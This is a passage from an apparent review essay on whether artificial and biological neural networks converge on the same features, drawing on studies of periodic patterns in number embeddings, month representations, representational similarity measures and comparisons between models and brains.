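We don't yet know whether mice and networks share a circuit. Ding and colleagues also used a connectome of part of the mouse visual cortex, and found that V1 neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed them. That result comes from only 19 input neurons and doesn't concern differences in frequency. If mice use the same circuit as InceptionV1, the connectome should show neurons that prefer fine detail exciting a two-part cell from one side of its field, and neurons that prefer coarse detail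 exciting it from the other. If the inputs are arranged differently, mice and networks will have the same kind of feature built in two ways, as flies and mice do for the direction of motion.

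## When should artificial networks converge?

Descent aside, the explanations of the biological cases predict that networks with separate random starting weights should be more alike under these conditions:

| Condition | Biological case | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Their inputs have the same statistics | Mice and zebrafish both compare colours where their surroundings are colourful | Networks trained on the same data form different features |
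| The task leaves few solutions | Optics led octopuses and vertebrates to similar lenses | Hard tasks lead to as much variety as easy ones |
| The variable has a fixed shape, such as a circle | Flies and zebrafish both represent heading as a bump that moves round a ring | Networks that learn the same cyclical variable often lack a loop |
| Their limits on resources match | Vertebrate retinas, which send everything through a thin optic nerve, have round receptive fields | Tight and loose limits lead to the same features |
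| They learn by the same rule | Ferrets and tree shrews have the same pinwheel density | Different training rules lead to the same features |

Networks should also share features more often than wiring, as flies and mice do when they detect the direction of motion with different circuits.

### Repeating patterns in number embeddings

The experiments in *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) test several of these predictions. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Fu, Zhou and colleagues studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Meta's Llama 3 models.

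They looked for anything in the embeddings that repeats at regular intervals as one counts upwards. If $v(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$ and there are $N$ numbers, the strength of a pattern that repeats every $T$ numbers is

$$P_T = \left\| \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} v(n)\, e^{-2\pi i n/T} \right\|^2$$

For $T = 2$, the exponential alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, so the formula subtracts the sum of the odd numbers' embeddings from the sum of the even numbers' embeddings. $P_2$ is therefore large if the two groups differ on average.

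Sharp peaks in strength, called Fourier spikes, appeared at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system that learned from ordinary text. These systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba, and older word vectors such as GloVe, which reflect only which words occur near each other. The spikes appeared even without a model, when Fu and colleagues replaced each number's embedding with a count of how often that number occurs in the text. People write in base ten and presumably use round numbers more often, so a spike may show only that a network has learned how common each number is.

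### Why a spike is not enough

A more demanding test is whether a simple classifier can read the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$ from the embedding. For $T = 2$ the remainder tells odd numbers from even ones, and for $T = 10$ it is the last digit. Fu and colleagues used linear probes, which work only with weighted sums of the embedding's entries, and scored them with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

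Random guessing gets the last digit right 10 per cent of the time, so a probe that is right 55 per cent of the time has a kappa of 0.5, or 50 on the percentage scale that Fu and colleagues use.

They proved that a probe cannot beat chance if there is no pattern with the right period, but that a strong pattern does not guarantee success. A one-number embedding shows why. Let $v(n)$ be 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, plus $B$ for every complete pair of numbers below $n$:

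| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding with $B = 0.1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Embedding with $B = 3$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

In both rows the odd numbers are on average 1 higher than the even ones, so the spike at period 2 has the same strength. In the first row, a cut at 0.6 separates odd from even. In the second row, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, so no single cut does much better than guessing, and with 1,000 numbers the best cut would classify 501 correctly.

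Real networks differ in the same way. Fu and colleagues trained several designs on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. A transformer reached a kappa of 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had a stronger spike at period 10 than the transformer, but its kappa was near zero. Its embeddings for numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the ten groups overlapped.

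### Changing the text

To find out what the transformer learned from, Fu and colleagues changed one thing about the training text at a time:

| Training text | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Only 64 neighbouring tokens visible | 72.0 |
| Only 2 neighbouring tokens visible | 40.6 |
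| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The swap moved whole sequences of numbers from one text to another, so the numbers kept their usual order but lost their connection to the words around them. The random draws kept only the overall frequency of each number. The spikes hardly changed in any of these runs.

Shared input statistics therefore predict the spikes very well, because the frequency of each number is enough to produce them. They also affect the usable remainder, which weakens as the text loses its structure. But they don't guarantee it, since the LSTM lacked it despite learning from the same unchanged text.

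### Changing the network and the optimizer

Fu and colleagues also trained two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and used two optimizers, Muon and AdamW. These are the kappas for the last digit:

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0 |

Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, raised its kappa to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd versus even. A design detail unrelated to numbers can therefore determine whether a network forms the feature.

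The optimizer mattered much less. Both optimizers led to nearly the same spikes and to strong probes in three different designs, and neither was always better. This counts against the prediction that the training rule determines the features, at least for these two rules. The biological version of the prediction has a similar problem. *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* argues that many Hebbian learning rules produce receptive fields like those of simple cells when trained on natural images. In these rules, connections strengthen depending on the activity of the cells at both ends. If the argument is right, species with different rules could end up with the same features, and we could not infer the rule from the features.

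### Networks that learn only addition

Predicting text involves so many tasks that it is a poor test of whether harder tasks have fewer solutions. Fu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on addition alone.

In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer cut into groups of three. Adding two groups $a$ and $b$ gives the group

$$c = (a + b + \text{carry}) \bmod 1000$$

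so $700 + 600$ leaves 300 and carries 1. Each group of the answer is a sum that wraps round, like hours on a clock. Networks trained with both optimizers developed the same spikes, and their probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

In the other version, no sum exceeded 999, so every number was one token and nothing wrapped around. The results then depended on the optimizer and on the seed that sets the random starting weights. The spikes appeared at different periods in different runs, and kappa stayed near zero.

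This fits the contravariance principle of Cao and Yamins. The nine-digit task included shorter numbers, so a network that solves it can also add three-digit numbers, which makes it the harder task by their definition. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only two seeds for each optimizer and some of the networks trained on three-digit addition never generalized beyond their training examples. With AdamW, the network from one seed eventually generalized and the other did not. Some of the variety is therefore between networks that solved the task and networks that failed, but the principle applies only to networks that solve it.

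The tokenizer also affects how hard a task is. Fu and colleagues trained networks on the same six-digit sums with two tokenizers, one that cut numbers into groups of three digits and one that left most numbers whole. The networks developed the usual patterns with the first tokenizer but none with the second. The tokenizer is therefore part of what Bosch and colleagues would call the network's Umwelt.

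The number system mattered too. In networks that learned addition in base 10, probes worked well for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. In base 15 they worked for 3, 5 and 15, and in base 16 they failed for every modulus. Fu and colleagues explain this by the factors of the base. Ten ($2 \times 5$) and fifteen ($3 \times 5$) are each the product of two smaller numbers with no common divisor greater than 1, so the network can split one wrap-around sum into two smaller independent ones. Sixteen has no such pair of factors. Three bases are a small sample, but the explanation can be tested on others. Probes should work for 3 and 4 in base 12, which is $3 \times 4$, and fail in base 9.

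### Months on a circle

Language models tend to represent the months as points on a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this circle to a regularity in text. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so March and May occur together about as often as August and October.

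Word vectors learn such relations almost directly. Their inner products approximate the pointwise mutual information of two words, the same quantity that Huh and colleagues derived for their idealised learners. The four seasons make a simple example, with invented values. Suppose the value is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and $-1$ for opposite ones. The arrows

$$(1,0),\quad (0,1),\quad (-1,0),\quad (0,-1)$$

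have exactly these inner products, and they lie on a circle. For any evenly spaced cycle of words with this kind of symmetry, Karkada and colleagues prove that the vectors consist of sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves are the largest, which is why the circle stands out. Historical years don't wrap round, and the theory predicts an open curve for them instead. Both shapes appeared in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model.

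Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The vectors still placed the months (excluding "May", which is also a verb) in a circle in the correct order. Many other words depend on the season ("ski" goes with December, "beach" with August), and these words link the months indirectly. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not.

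The prediction about fixed shapes therefore held for the months. But it is not independent of the prediction about input statistics, because the networks never experience a year and learn the circle only from text. The proof also covers only word vectors, whereas large language models adjust their representations to the context. For example, the months form a clearer circle when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Fu and colleagues note that nobody has checked whether the gap between a visible pattern and a usable one also exists for months and days of the week.

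### Are large models growing more alike?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about whole representations rather than single concepts such as numbers or months. Whether large models appear to be converging depends partly on how one measures similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which size raises the similarity scores of unrelated models. Wider layers represent each input with more numbers, which raises the scores some measures give by chance. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which tends to be higher when there are more pairs.

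To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its response to a picture of a dog might line up with the other model's response to a sentence about a bridge. They repeat this many times and take the score $\tau$ that shuffled inputs exceed only 5 per cent of the time. If the real score is $s$ and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

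A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison by Huh and colleagues on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Some measures compare all the similarities between inputs. For one of these, linear CKA, the correction reduced the correlation between the scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another kind of measure compares only which inputs are nearest to each other. By chance, two models of any width would share about 1 per cent of the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs. For this measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are near each other. They regard this as a refinement of the hypothesis rather than a refutation, because models that shared the whole structure would also share neighbours.

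In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. They added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs into one tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. These trees also grew more alike as models became more capable.

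They then required the distances to match as well. A link that two models share counts for

$$w = e^{-|\log(d_X/d_Y)|/\tau}$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and $\tau$ here sets how strict the test is. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the link counts for 0.91 when $\tau = 1$ and for almost nothing when $\tau = 0.01$. As the test became stricter, the similarity fell and depended less and less on capability, both among neighbours and across the trees. At the strictest setting, $\tau = 0.0001$, even a difference of 1 per cent counts as no match, so failure there means little. The decline at milder settings is more informative, because the derivation by Huh and colleagues leads to equal inner products and therefore equal distances. Models seem to agree on which things are related much more than on how closely. Either they are still far from the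 endpoint that the derivation describes, or that endpoint is wrong.

### Are models converging with brains?

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, make the strongest case that the dimensions networks share with each other are also the ones they share with the brain. They compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions, each a direction in some network's activity, across networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Many dimensions recurred in diverse networks, and these were also the ones that best matched human brain scans. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

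That last result could mean that brains and networks share a small common core. It could also mean that brain scans, which average over large numbers of neurons, register only a few coarse distinctions, so nothing else in a network could match the scans.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a similar result from 162 vision models, this time with recordings from macaque neurons. Dimensions that recurred across the models predicted both the activity of the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, and people's similarity judgements better than dimensions specific to one model did. The recurring dimensions mostly separated kinds of object, and people found them easier to interpret. But the dimensions specific to single models contributed just as much to each model's overall representation, which means that much of what a vision model represents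 is not universal by this measure.

The same study supports the prediction that the task matters. It includes the Taskonomy models, a family of networks that learned different visual tasks from the same pictures. All of them scored low on universality, but tasks that depend on meaning led to more universal dimensions than tasks about geometry or two-dimensional image properties. If natural images alone determined the features, the choice of task should have made little difference.

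*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence against convergence with brains. Metamers are different stimuli that a system responds to in the same way, as when a mixture of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow light. They reveal a system's invariances, which are the changes it ignores. Feather and colleagues found that the invariances of artificial networks differ from those of biological ones. Comparisons that use only photographs can miss such differences, because a network could match a brain on every photograph in a test and still respond to some patch of noise exactly as it does to a photograph of a dog.

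Defenders of convergence can reply that such noise doesn't occur in ordinary life, so neither evolution nor training would have favoured a particular response to it. This is a fair defence of the limited claim that systems agree on natural inputs, but not of the claim that they compute the same features, because two systems with the same features would also agree on the noise.

Bosch and colleagues would attribute Chen and Bonner's universal dimensions to the human Umwelt that the networks share through their photographs and tasks. They add that models rarely reach the noise ceiling, the best score that the brain data allow, so the models lack something that people share with one another. Chen and Bonner can answer that their networks formed the same dimensions despite differing in architecture, task and data. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need networks trained on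 images that no person framed, such as footage from a camera on an animal's head.

The measured similarity can also be real but modest. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, trained pairs of networks to form a compact code for each category of picture. The codes of separately trained networks had a correlation of 0.35. The average of 30 networks had correlations of 0.14 and 0.29 with two models of how people organise concepts. All the networks used an image-processing component that other researchers had already trained, which may explain some of the similarity.

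### Wiring and resource limits

The prediction that features should recur more than wiring has held so far. A transformer passes information between tokens by attention, while Mamba-2 keeps a running summary of the text, yet a probe can read a number's last digit from the embeddings of both. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found considerably more agreement between architectures in the topological structure of the networks' activity (how its states connect) than in other properties. But agreement between different designs is little evidence of how often two networks of the same design form the same circuit, and Fu and colleagues didn't trace circuits in their networks.

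Nobody has tested the prediction about resource limits directly on number embeddings. The closest evidence comes from eight published language models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters. In all of them, probes recovered the remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. For division by 7, probes did well above chance only on DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model, with a kappa of 84. For division by 3, they were at chance on GPT-2 and almost perfect on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Size is not the only factor, since a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model reached 99 and a Llama model of similar size only 74. The models also learned from different texts, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

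In the experiment on months, the vocabulary had about 25,000 words and each word's vector had 1,000 entries. With as many entries as words, the vectors could have reproduced every co-occurrence value separately, including the deleted ones, and the circle would have vanished. With fewer entries, they had to rely on patterns that many words share. A tight limit on vector size may therefore make separately trained networks more alike, because it leaves room only for the strongest regularities. Researchers could check this by training one design on one collection of text with several embedding sizes and measuring how well the features of separately trained copies match at each size.
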